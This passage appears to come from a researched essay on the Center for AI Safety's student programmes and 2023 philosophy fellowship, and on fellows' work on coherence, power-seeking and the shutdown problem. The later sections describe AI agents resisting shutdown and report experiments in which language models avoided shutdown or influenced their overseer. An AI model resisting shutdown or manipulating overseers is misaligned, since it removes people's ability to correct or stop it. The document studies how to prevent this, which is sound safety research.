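| Autumn 2022 | 26 September to 18 November | At least 5 | $1,000, only for people eligible to work in the US |
| Spring 2023 | 20 February to 21 April | At least 5 | $500 |
| Summer 2023 | 12 June to 14 August | 5 to 10 | $500, for eligible students |

The autumn run was also rushed. Prospective facilitators had five days to apply and participants had eight. When a forum reader complained that this looked amateurish, the organisers replied that they had become responsible for the programme only a couple of weeks earlier, because of unforeseen events, and that they preferred a small run to none.

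The Center for AI Safety offered two tracks that autumn. The introductory track covered the debate about existential risk alongside the research, while the advanced track was for people who already knew the arguments and wanted to start contributing. Each week included about an hour of recorded lectures, one to two hours of reading, one to two hours of written work and an hour of discussion. CAIS had evidently learned from the breakout rooms, and now recruited facilitators with a strong background in both deep learning and AI safety, paid them about $30 an hour and gave them their own sections to lead. A section could meet in person if a facilitator was available at a local university.

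Students' hourly pay fell between summer 2022 and summer 2023. A scholar who worked the expected hours in the first summer earned between $12.50 and about $17 an hour. The autumn stipend came to as much as $25 an hour for five hours a week, but the summer 2023 stipend came to between about $6 and $12.50 an hour.

The two 2023 cohorts together introduced about 100 students, researchers and industry engineers to AI safety, according to the Center for AI Safety's review of that year. It is not clear whether this counts everyone who enrolled or only those who finished. CAIS does not seem to have published a figure for autumn 2022, or a survey of any of the three cohorts like the one for the summer scholars.

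### Putting a number on the benefit

In July 2023, CAIS published *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which estimated the value of ML Safety Scholars and several other programmes in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, by a research scientist who is at peak productivity and of average ability for the machine-learning field.

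The expected number of QARYs from one participant is

s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · k(t) dt

Here s is the value of the person's likely job compared with a research scientist's, allowing for the chance that they never become a researcher. The modellers counted a professor as 10 scientists and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one. The variable a is the person's research ability. The integral covers a career over 60 years and includes hours of research (h), the relevance of the topic (r), productivity compared with the person's peak (p), the discount for research done later (d), and the probability of still working in AI (k). The benefit of a programme is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

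The modellers first considered a simple programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. The students graduate in two years and then work until year 60. The programme leads them to study adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Ignoring productivity, discounting and the chance of leaving AI, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Ten students add 11.6, which is 58 QARYs per million dollars.

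They then replaced these simple assumptions with more realistic ones, a few at a time. For ML Safety Scholars, on a budget of $330,000, the estimate changed as follows:

| Considerations included so far | Estimated benefit in QARYs |
|---|---|
| Cost and number of students | 64 |
| Also the chance and type of research career | 90 |
| Also ability and relevance of research | 340 |
| Also productivity, leaving AI and discounting | 6.4 |

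The last step has such a large effect because most of the students' research is years away. The modellers discount future work by 20% a year, so a year of work done a decade from now counts about a tenth as much as a year of work done today.

The result for ML Safety Scholars was 19 QARYs per million dollars. The same method gave 140 for a well-funded student group at a top university, 340 for stipends to undergraduates who already had a safety research opportunity, and 35 for paying a very able doctoral student to study trojans for five years. The programme scored low mainly because the modellers assumed it would only slightly change the relevance of students' later research. That assumption seems reasonable because 90% of the graduates had been in contact with effective altruism or AI safety before the course, and many might have gone into safety research anyway.

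The results also depend most on the assumptions about relevance. CAIS considered trojan research ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and gave some other research a value of zero. A 10% chance of moving a student to a topic worth 100 counts the same as a 1% chance of moving them to a topic worth 1,000, and researchers disagree about such values by orders of magnitude. The modellers acknowledged that two plausible views could give results a thousand times apart. The discount rate greatly affects the totals but usually not the ranking, because most student programmes produce researchers at about the same time.

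Most of the inputs were guesses, which the modellers said were made second-hand "following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted. They offered the models as a way to make disagreements explicit, and the models are useful for that, since anyone who thinks the summer programme was worth more can point to the number they would change. When a reader asked which inputs came from CAIS's own views and which from evidence such as feedback surveys, CAIS cited its staff's expertise and surveys of practitioners. The estimate of 6.4 QARYs is therefore a forecast about students like the scholars and is not based on records of the scholars' actual careers.

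Woodside wrote that the real test would be what the graduates were doing later, and planned to survey them in spring 2023. Neither Woodside nor CAIS appears to have published such a survey. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a study of more than 600 former fellows based on their LinkedIn profiles, focused on late-stage fellowships whose graduates might be expected to go straight into AI safety jobs, whereas most of the summer scholars still had at least a year of their degrees left.

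## The 2023 philosophy fellowship

In August 2022, as the summer scholars were finishing their course, CAIS began advertising a paid, seven-month fellowship in San Francisco for academic philosophers to work on AI safety. Applicants did not need any experience with AI.

The Center for AI Safety's *About Us*, on the fellowship's website, described the field's concepts as "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined" and argued that philosophers were especially suited to clarifying them. According to the center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, a philosopher would find an unclear concept in the AI safety literature, analyse it using existing philosophy, and publish the result. Researchers and decision-makers could then reconsider which dangers are most urgent and change their plans.

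The technical course's distinction between honesty and truthfulness is an example of this kind of clarification. Nicholas Laskowski, one of the fellows, worked on a framework for thinking about honest models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Nicholas Laskowski*.

CAIS also pointed out that philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, Peter Railton and David Chalmers had helped develop the field. Carlsmith noted in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that many others also sense that alignment is partly a philosophical problem and not only a scientific one.

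Some of the concepts do seem to have been unclear, since zeshen had trouble telling alignment from robustness. But a forum commenter helped with that without any fellowship, so the confusion alone does not show that the field needed professional philosophers.

It is harder to show that clearer concepts change what technical researchers do. The best example is probably Elliott Thornley, who wrote about AI shutdown during the fellowship. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley*, Thornley now uses decision theory to design and train agents that will not resist being shut down. But Thornley moved into technical work, whereas CAIS had mostly imagined philosophers guiding the technical work of others.

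*Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) presented the plan to the Effective Altruism Forum on 7 September. In a comment, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, suggested more problems for the fellows, starting with metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. The suggestion raises the awkward question of how to judge the fellows' own work, because philosophers have no agreed test for whether someone has clarified a concept or merely added another opinion about it.

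Two of the fellows, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, later questioned how the field defines itself. They argued in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that people should judge all efforts to reduce harm from AI on their merits, without "drawing arbitrary distinctions between them". During the fellowship, they had written a newspaper article about AI's present and future harms. CAIS had invited this sort of disagreement, since its suggested topics included flaws in the existing arguments about existential risk.

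### Terms and money

CAIS offered each fellow a $60,000 grant and $20,000 for housing, according to *Research Fellow*, its advertisement on the philosophy jobs site PhilJobs. It also covered student fees, travel, and daily lunch and dinner. The programme was due to run from 9 January to 4 August 2023. CAIS advertised eight places but expected between 8 and 15 fellows. Doctoral students in philosophy could apply, as could anyone who already had a doctorate, including professors.

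Some forum readers regretted that the entry requirements were so high. CAIS replied that it would consider an undergraduate with significant research experience. Another reader was unsure about taking seven months away from a doctorate and asked whether the programme would run again. Zhang answered that CAIS would be excited to repeat it the following year if all went well. CAIS does not appear to have repeated the fellowship. *Field Building* lists it among CAIS's past projects, and its next fellowship, in 2026, was for social scientists and lawyers.

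Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* dates the main grant for the fellowship to February 2023, a month after the planned start. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,433,000, which also supported a workshop on adversarial robustness and prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference. Twelve full packages of $80,000 would come to $960,000, about two thirds of the grant, leaving $473,000 for the workshop, the prizes and the fellowship's other costs.

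### The fellows and their guests

CAIS hosted a dozen fellows. The table gives the posts and research interests of eleven of them, from their Center for AI Safety profiles.

| Fellow | Post in 2023 | Research interests |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell Barrington | Doctoral student, University of Michigan | Training AI agents to obey absolute constraints |
| William D'Alessandro | Postdoctoral fellow, Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy | Moral philosophy and AI safety |
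| J. Dmitri Gallow | Senior research fellow, Dianoia Institute of Philosophy, Australian Catholic University | Decision theory and power-seeking |
| Simon Goldstein | Associate professor, Australian Catholic University | Agents built on language models |
| Jacqueline Harding | Doctoral student, Stanford University | Interpreting neural networks; present harms |
| Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini | Assistant professor, Rutgers University–Newark | AI wellbeing; conflict between AI systems |
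| Nicholas Laskowski | Assistant professor, University of Maryland | Honest AI |
| Harry Lloyd | Doctoral student, Yale University | Moral uncertainty and machine ethics |
| Robert Long | Recent doctoral graduate, New York University | Possible AI sentience |
| Nathaniel Sharadin | Assistant professor, University of Hong Kong | AI regulation, research ethics and alignment |
| Elliott Thornley | Postdoctoral research fellow, University of Oxford | Coherence and shutdown |

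The fellows were much further along in their careers than the summer scholars. Four of the eleven were already assistant or associate professors, so they could teach the subject and supervise students when they went home.

Thirteen guests came to speak. Nine were philosophers or ethicists, including Railton, Hilary Greaves, Shelly Kagan, L.A. Paul and Lara Buchak. The others were AI researchers: Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah from DeepMind, Jacob Steinhardt from Berkeley and David Krueger from Cambridge.

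Most of the fellows whose later careers are easy to trace have stayed in academic philosophy. Goldstein is now at the University of Hong Kong, where Sharadin already worked, according to Lawfare's *Simon Goldstein*. Thornley is a postdoctoral associate at MIT. D'Alessandro is an assistant professor at William & Mary in Virginia, according to PhilPeople's *William D'Alessandro*. Kirk-Giannini is still at Rutgers University, and Laskowski is still at Maryland, according to the MINT Lab's *Nick Laskowski*. Harding expected to finish the Stanford doctorate in 2026, according to *Harding CV*. Gallow's institute in Australia has closed, and the MINT Lab's *J. Dimitri Gallow* lists Gallow as a research affiliate. Long left the usual academic path and founded Eleos AI, according to Anghami's *We're Not Ready for AI Consciousness*. Eleos studies whether AI systems could have experiences or interests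 that matter morally.

### Eighteen, 21 or more than 25 papers

Midway through the programme, the fellows posted drafts on the Alignment Forum for feedback, under the title *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*. This was a sensible way to reach technical researchers, who seldom read philosophy journals.

CAIS has since given different totals for the fellows' papers. On the fellowship's page it counted "eighteen original papers, soon to be published". The news on that page, which runs to 24 October 2023, lists thirteen, nine of them drafts and four journal articles. The eighteen therefore seem to include unpublished drafts and some papers not in the news. Laskowski's profile, for instance, listed a draft on honest AI as "coming soon".

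At the end of the year, the Center for AI Safety (2023) raised its count to 21 "research papers on AI safety". The count probably still included drafts, because philosophy journals are slow. For example, D'Alessandro released a draft in May 2023, and *Philosophical Studies* accepted the finished paper a year later.

In 2026 the Center for AI Safety wrote that the fellowship had resulted in "more than 25 papers". The increase probably comes from work that fellows finished after leaving San Francisco, but it is unclear how much of this later work CAIS counts. For example, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the areas of AI safety where philosophers can contribute most, and CAIS could reasonably count that paper or leave it out.

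The totals are also a poor measure of how much the fellows did by themselves. According to *Simon Goldstein*, Goldstein wrote about shutdown with Pamela Robinson, a philosopher at the Australian National University. CAIS staff and affiliates helped write a survey of AI deception. One of the four articles published in 2023, on whether language models can replace human participants in research, is only loosely connected to AI safety.

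Other philosophers have cited some of the papers. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, cites Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini among its examples of careful work on threats from AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss Gallow's paper on power-seeking, although Goldstein and Gallow had been fellows together. Neither citation shows that technical researchers changed their plans, as CAIS had hoped they would.

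### The special issue, the workshops and the book

Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. They asked for papers by 1 November 2023 and received more than 30. CAIS then counted about 21 papers by the fellows, four of which were already in other journals. Even if the fellows had submitted all the rest, more than a dozen submissions would have come from other people. This is better evidence of wider interest than the counts of the fellows' papers.

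At least some of the special issue seems to have appeared in 2025. PhilPeople places Thornley's paper on shutdown at pages 1653 to 1680 of the journal's volume for that year. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro 2024), which first came out online, starts on page 1681. Two fellows' papers on AI safety would be unlikely to appear side by side in an ordinary issue. PhilArchive lists a paper on AI deception by Christian Tarsney, who was not a fellow, as forthcoming in the same journal, and it may belong to the special issue too.

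If this is right, two fellows published in an issue edited by another fellow and the head of CAIS. That does not mean the papers were weak, but the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* accepted a paper by Harding, and *Inquiry* accepted one by Sharadin. The editors who accepted those two papers had no such connection to the programme, so their decisions are stronger evidence that independent philosophers valued the work.

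CAIS credits the fellows with starting three workshops at leading philosophy conferences. They also received $50,000 for a workshop bringing together technical and conceptual researchers. Sharadin created another workshop at the University of Hong Kong, according to CAIS's page *Nathaniel Sharadin*. It took place on 14 and 15 March 2024, and the AI&Humanity Lab's page *AI Benchmarking Workshop* invited computer scientists and philosophers to discuss the nature and purpose of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems.

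The university's AI&Humanity Lab hosted that workshop, and Goldstein, Kirk-Giannini and Sharadin spoke at another of its events. But the lab did not depend on CAIS. The philosopher Herman Cappelen and a colleague had won their own public grant for 2023/4 to study whether AI systems and humans can understand each other. The fellowship probably strengthened the lab's links with AI safety researchers, but there is little reason to think the lab exists because of it.

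CAIS also said at the end of 2023 that the fellows had started two books. In 2026 it mentioned only one, an "upcoming book with Oxford University Press", without giving a title. The book does not appear to have come out by late 2026.

### What would probably have happened anyway

The best test would compare the fellows with applicants whom CAIS interviewed but turned down. CAIS does not appear to have published such a comparison, but the fellows' earlier careers give some clues.

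Long had been a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risks, and Chalmers had been one of his doctoral advisers, according to the Foresight Institute's *Robert Long*. Long would very likely have kept working on AI sentience without the fellowship. Kirk-Giannini had started working partly on AI as a graduate student. Thornley released a draft on coherence on 20 February 2023, six weeks after the fellowship's planned start, and may well have begun writing it before the fellowship began.

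The fellowship is more likely to have changed the work of Goldstein, who had written a dissertation on dynamic semantics, a theory of how sentences change what people in a conversation take for granted. Laskowski, who works mainly in moral and social philosophy, developed two projects on language models while at CAIS.

Even these two might have come to AI another way. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after applications had closed, and many more philosophers then became interested in AI. Löhr introduced a new journal for the subject in *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"*. Henke (2025) advertised six-week AI fellowships at the University of London in *Visiting Fellowship*. FIG, a part-time research programme, recruited postgraduates to work 5 to 10 hours a week on projects on philosophy and safe AI. This would have suited the forum reader who could not leave a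 doctorate for seven months.

I would give CAIS the most credit for work that depended on these particular people meeting. Harding, D'Alessandro, Laskowski and Long came from Stanford, Munich, Maryland and New York, and within six months they had published the article on research participants together. The fellowship probably also contributed a lot to the special issue, since one of its editors was a fellow and the other ran CAIS. I am less sure about the partnership between Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, because both did their doctorates at Rutgers and they might have worked together anyway.

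## Fellows' research on coherence, power-seeking and shutdown

A familiar argument about advanced AI is roughly that a capable agent will act as if it were maximising some quantity, and that it will resist being turned off because it can usually get more of that quantity, whatever it is, by staying switched on and gaining resources. During the fellowship, Elliott Thornley criticised the usual support for the claim that capable agents will act like maximisers, and J. Dmitri Gallow examined whether having goals leads to power-seeking. Thornley also looked for kinds of agent that would not resist shutdown, as did Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson in separate work.

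### Coherence and incomplete preferences

An agent that maximises expected utility gives every outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. It prefers a 60% chance of utility 10 (and 0 otherwise) to a certain utility of 5, because 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Many writers on AI safety have said that "coherence theorems" show that sufficiently advanced agents will look like expected utility maximisers. Thornley denied this in *There are no coherence theorems*, posted under the forum name EJT. The argument he disputes has two premises. The first is that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in no such respect. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced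 agents will not follow dominated strategies.

Thornley reviewed the theorems that people cite for the opening claim and found that none supports it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an agent can be represented as an expected utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

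Completeness is the axiom that matters most here. Writing X ≽ Y for "the agent likes X at least as much as Y", it says:

for all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (or both)

Completeness requires more than that an agent offered X and Y pick one of them. An agent can lack a preference in two ways, and completeness allows only the first, which is indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar comes with the egg. Philosophers call this second case a preferential gap.

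The usual argument for completeness uses a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off than it needed to be even though it knew every offer in advance. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, and has a preferential gap between B and each of the others. It first chooses whether to keep A or move on to a second choice, between B and A−. It has no preference for A over B, so it may move on. It has no preference for B over A− either, so it may then take A−, which leaves it a dollar worse off than if it had kept A.

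The agent did not have to do this. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up A would reject A− and take the album, which it does not consider worse than A.

The policy also never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and the agent can look ahead. If the policy ruled out the agent's favorite remaining option, that option would have to be worse than something the agent had turned down. By transitivity, every remaining option the agent liked less would also be worse than what it had turned down, and an agent that looked ahead would not have moved on to those options.

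John Wentworth had suggested a simpler policy of trading only for something strictly better. This prevents the loss above but fails when an agent holding A can swap it for B, and then swap B for A+, an improved version of A. Wentworth's agent refuses the first swap, so it never gets A+.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, in which the agent's preferences force it to lose. It relies on the principle that a choice's rationality does not depend on parts of the decision tree the agent can no longer reach. Thornley's policy violates this principle because it takes past offers into account. Thornley replied that Gustafsson's argument is about what rationality requires, whereas the AI argument depends on a prediction of what advanced agents will do. An agent can remember what it turned down and has good reason to do so.

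Readers on LessWrong first objected to the title. One called it "just straightforwardly wrong", since the theorems exist and are about coherence. The reader said the same reasoning would let someone claim that there are no impossibility theorems about voting, just because people can question those theorems' assumptions. Thornley replied that the post used earlier authors' definition of a coherence theorem, and that the argument would still fail under a looser one.

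Another complaint was that Thornley had attacked a straw man, since hardly anyone had denied that a very powerful AI could maximise expected utility except in some tiny matter that never comes up. Thornley said the target was a weaker claim, that every agent that does not maximise expected utility would follow a dominated strategy in at least some situation.

The title's wording is open to dispute, but Thornley's narrower point still holds despite these replies. He removes one reason to expect complete preferences but does not show that real systems will lack them, and ordinary training may well produce them anyway. More usefully, a critic asked for a concrete example of a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley replied, "Working on it," and the later work on shutdown is an attempt to provide one.

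### Power-seeking with random desires

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will find many of the same means useful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of these means includes self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, self-improvement and acquiring resources. Bostrom concluded that a superintelligent machine would lead to existential catastrophe by default.

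Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to test whether agents are biased towards some kinds of action regardless of their particular goals. The paper supposes that an agent's basic desires are chosen at random, which is one way to represent knowing nothing about them. If most randomly chosen desires still make some kind of action rational, there is a bias towards it. Gallow posted a draft, titled *Instrumental Convergence?*, during the fellowship.

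Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. For example, suppose agents assign each outcome a random value between 0 and 1, and can choose outcome 1 for certain, outcome 2 for certain, or a coin toss between outcomes 3 and 4. The coin toss is worth the average of two random values, which is less likely to be extreme than a single value. It is therefore the best option for about 29% of agents, compared with about 35% for each certain outcome.

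There is also a bias towards keeping one's desires, as Bostrom expected. Suppose the agent will later choose between two outcomes. It will pick the one it now prefers if it keeps its present desires, but it may pick the other if its desires are replaced at random.

The last bias is towards choices that leave more options for later. If one door led to a single outcome and another led to a choice of two, two thirds of random agents would find their favourite of the three outcomes behind the second door.

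Gallow finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the biases give weak support at best to his prediction of catastrophe. Staying switched on or having money often goes with keeping options open, but an agent left running in a sealed box has very few options. An agent that wants options also need not take them away from people.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a result by Alexander Turner and colleagues about reward functions, which assign a score to each state. They showed that for most reward functions in their models, an agent does best by avoiding states that lead only back to themselves. Models often represent shutdown as such a state, so only an unusual reward function makes shutdown attractive. But Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at others' expense. Predicting that humanity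 loses control would also require showing that agents would regard disempowering everyone as necessary for avoiding shutdown.

Developers don't pick goals at random, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered only reward functions that fit an agent's training. After training, their agent meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Any reward function that favours shutting down can be changed by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the future, it then prefers to carry on. The swap involves only states that never came up in training, so both functions fit the training equally well. If there are ten such states to swap, at least ten reward functions lead the agent to avoid shutdown for each one that leads it to shut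 down.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to counting all these functions as equally likely. A system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one, because models learn what theft is and apply this to new cases. The objection seems right about the counting, but it does not settle how well a model's training on ordinary requests will carry over to a request to shut down.

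Thorstad also notes that an agent may have several goals, and that an existential catastrophe would ruin some of them. Showing that self-preservation helps with one goal does not show that the agent will pursue self-preservation when doing so would harm its other goals.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes even the bias towards keeping one's desires. It argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it still has. Nathaniel Sharadin, another of the fellows, makes a more basic point in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal and examining whether existing philosophical accounts are adequate.

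### The shutdown problem in three theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) is about how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The paper deals with agents that know they can be switched off and are able to interfere. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero is easy to switch off because it doesn't know that anyone could do so and can't interfere. Nate Soares and colleagues posed the problem in 2015. Thornley proved three theorems about why it is hard, and they apply to more kinds of agent than the earlier results.

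In the setting for the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, in which case it expects people to press it with probability g. It can also try to prevent this, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to h. Let P stand for what the agent expects if someone presses the button, and U for what it expects if nobody does. Its actions then amount to these lotteries:

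- Prevent: fP + (1 − f)U
- Leave: gP + (1 − g)U
- Cause: hP + (1 − h)U

The theorem has six conditions:

- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer.
- **Backward Induction:** it thinks at least one step ahead.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** it does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.
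- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** it does not care about moving probability between things it is indifferent between.
- **Transitivity:** if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- **Better Chances:** it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

Given these, an agent that prefers U to P will reliably choose Prevent, and one that prefers P to U will reliably choose Cause. People keep control of the button only if the agent has no preference between U and P.

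The Second Theorem implies that this will be rare. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. If the agent has no preference between X and Y, it prefers anything better than X to Y, and prefers Y to anything worse than X. The same holds with X and Y exchanged.

Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It may run for a short or long time before shutdown, and may find between 0 and 5 facts in that time. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Under the theorem, the agent can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs, so it will prefer one run to the other in at least 30.

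Tampering with the button usually costs time or effort, and one might hope that this would put an agent off. The Third Theorem concerns that hope. Write ⟨5, 5⟩ for a run in which the agent achieves 5 units of its goal at each of two steps, and ⟨5, shutdown⟩ for one that ends after the first. Suppose the agent is patient enough to prefer ⟨4, 8⟩ to ⟨5, 5⟩, and ⟨5, 5⟩ to ⟨6, 2⟩. By Completeness, there are three possibilities:

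- It prefers ⟨5, 5⟩ to ⟨5, shutdown⟩. Then it also prefers ⟨4, 8⟩ to ⟨5, shutdown⟩, and will give up a unit now to avoid shutdown later.
- It prefers ⟨5, shutdown⟩ to ⟨5, 5⟩. Then it also prefers ⟨5, shutdown⟩ to ⟨6, 2⟩, and will give up a unit now to bring shutdown about.
- It is indifferent, in which case both results follow.

The general theorem assumes that the agent will trade an earlier loss for a later gain in at least one case, and will refuse the reverse trade in at least one case. It also assumes Option Set Independence and Transitivity, and that the agent cares only about what it achieves at each step and when it shuts down. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice, which is awkward because patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful.

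Thorstad's main reply is that, in the First Theorem, nobody has asked the agent to do anything. A dog that would like to eat something disgusting off the pavement may still drop it when told to. A request to shut down gives an agent evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares what people want has a further reason to comply. It may prefer shutting down after a request, or it may care whether it tampers with the button in defiance of one. Thorstad grants that developers may not always get agents to do what they want, but thinks this is far from showing that an agent would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

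Thornley had considered training agents to dislike tampering with the shutdown button, but it is hard to check that such training has worked. "Button manipulation" is a complicated idea, and developers can't yet inspect a system well enough to be confident that its aversion is general and strong.

Thorstad reviews some experimental evidence on how models respond to shutdown requests. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models avoided shutting down between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to allow the shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The most forceful wording cut Grok 4's rate to 2%. A DeepMind team later removed the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Unclear instructions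 therefore account for much of the resistance. But the researchers didn't give any model a strong goal that conflicted with the request, which is the case Thornley has in mind.

### Agents with no preference about when they shut down

Thornley's two theorems about usefulness assume complete preferences, which the coherence post had argued a capable agent could do without. Thornley combined these points in *The Shutdown Problem*, a February 2024 forum post that proposed training agents to have a particular kind of incomplete preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) develops the idea and renames it, after Thornley called the old name, the Incomplete Preferences Proposal, "terrible".

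POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is, roughly, one possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST has many preferences between lives of the same length, so it can still pursue goals, but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Preferences are defined by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

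An agent that chooses randomly between definite run lengths sounds dangerous, because it might decide at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that in the real world an agent can never be certain how long it will run. Every length remains possible whether the agent resists or allows shutdown, so it is choosing between lotteries, and the random choice between definite lengths does not arise.

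To work out what it will do instead, Thornley adds a plausible assumption about competent agents, called Neutrality. An agent with no preference between a short life and a long one will not give anything up to make the long one more likely. Similarly, if an ice cream shop picked your flavour by spinning a wheel and you had no preference among the flavours, you would not bribe the server to bias the wheel.

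Consider an agent that wants only paperclips. It can allow shutdown, or resist at a cost of one paperclip:

| | If it runs for one step | If it runs for two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips will resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each possible length of time before shutdown, finds that allowing shutdown gives an extra paperclip in each case, and allows it. POST does not improve the agent's goal, so Thornley offers it as a backup for when alignment fails. The proof applies only where resisting requires the agent to give up something it values. Thornley expects that it nearly always will, but the proof would not cover a method of resistance that required no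 such sacrifice.

Thorstad compares this reasoning to the bad argument that you should not pay tax because, whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept the money. The mistake is to ignore that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had anticipated the comparison. The tax argument fails because you prefer paying and staying free to keeping the money and going to jail. The POST agent has no such preference between a long life with more paperclips and a short one with fewer.

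This answers the charge of bad reasoning, but Thorstad's complaint about performance is harder to answer. People often want an agent to run longer because it will get more done. A neutral agent, which does not care how long it runs, gives up those gains, which can be arbitrarily large. Thornley thinks neutral agents would still be useful because they would act like a person who is certain they cannot change the date of their death. Such a person can still save money and plan for next year. But a neutral agent would not use any resources just to avoid an accidental shutdown, even if its user wanted it to.

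### Testing the proposal

The training method changes how developers reward an agent. The agent plays the same small game many times, without remembering earlier rounds, and can choose a short or a long run each time. In round i, it receives the following reward for collecting a coin of value c:

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of long runs. If λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, an agent that chose the long run in the first two rounds gets a multiplier of 0.9 for choosing it again and about 1.11 for switching to the short run. The agent has no memory, so it can't deliberately take turns, and its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible.

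Thornley, Roman and colleagues introduced this reward in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) and tested it on simple agents that moved around a grid collecting coins. The agents learned the intended behavior, but each had trained on a single grid.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), again including Thornley, tested whether the behaviour carries over to new grids. They trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. Every grid had a button that delayed shutdown. They measured neutrality by how randomly an agent chose between two lengths, with 1 meaning an even split, and usefulness by the share of available coins it collected, given the length it chose.

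In April 2026 the team also reported results for a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. When the model could gain a higher expected reward by influencing its human overseer, training cut the rate at which it did so from 91% to 47%. This is weak evidence for Neutrality, because the model had learned to choose at random between two options and might simply have been doing so again.

The team's June 2026 update, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, has a better test, which used two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 2,048 training questions about everyday work such as writing a policy memo. Each question offered a better and a worse result for a short run, and a better and a worse result for a long run. The table combines the results for the grid agents and the new language models. PPO and A2C are standard training algorithms.

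| System | Neutrality without the new reward | Neutrality with it | Usefulness without it | Usefulness with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent, PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Grid agent, A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

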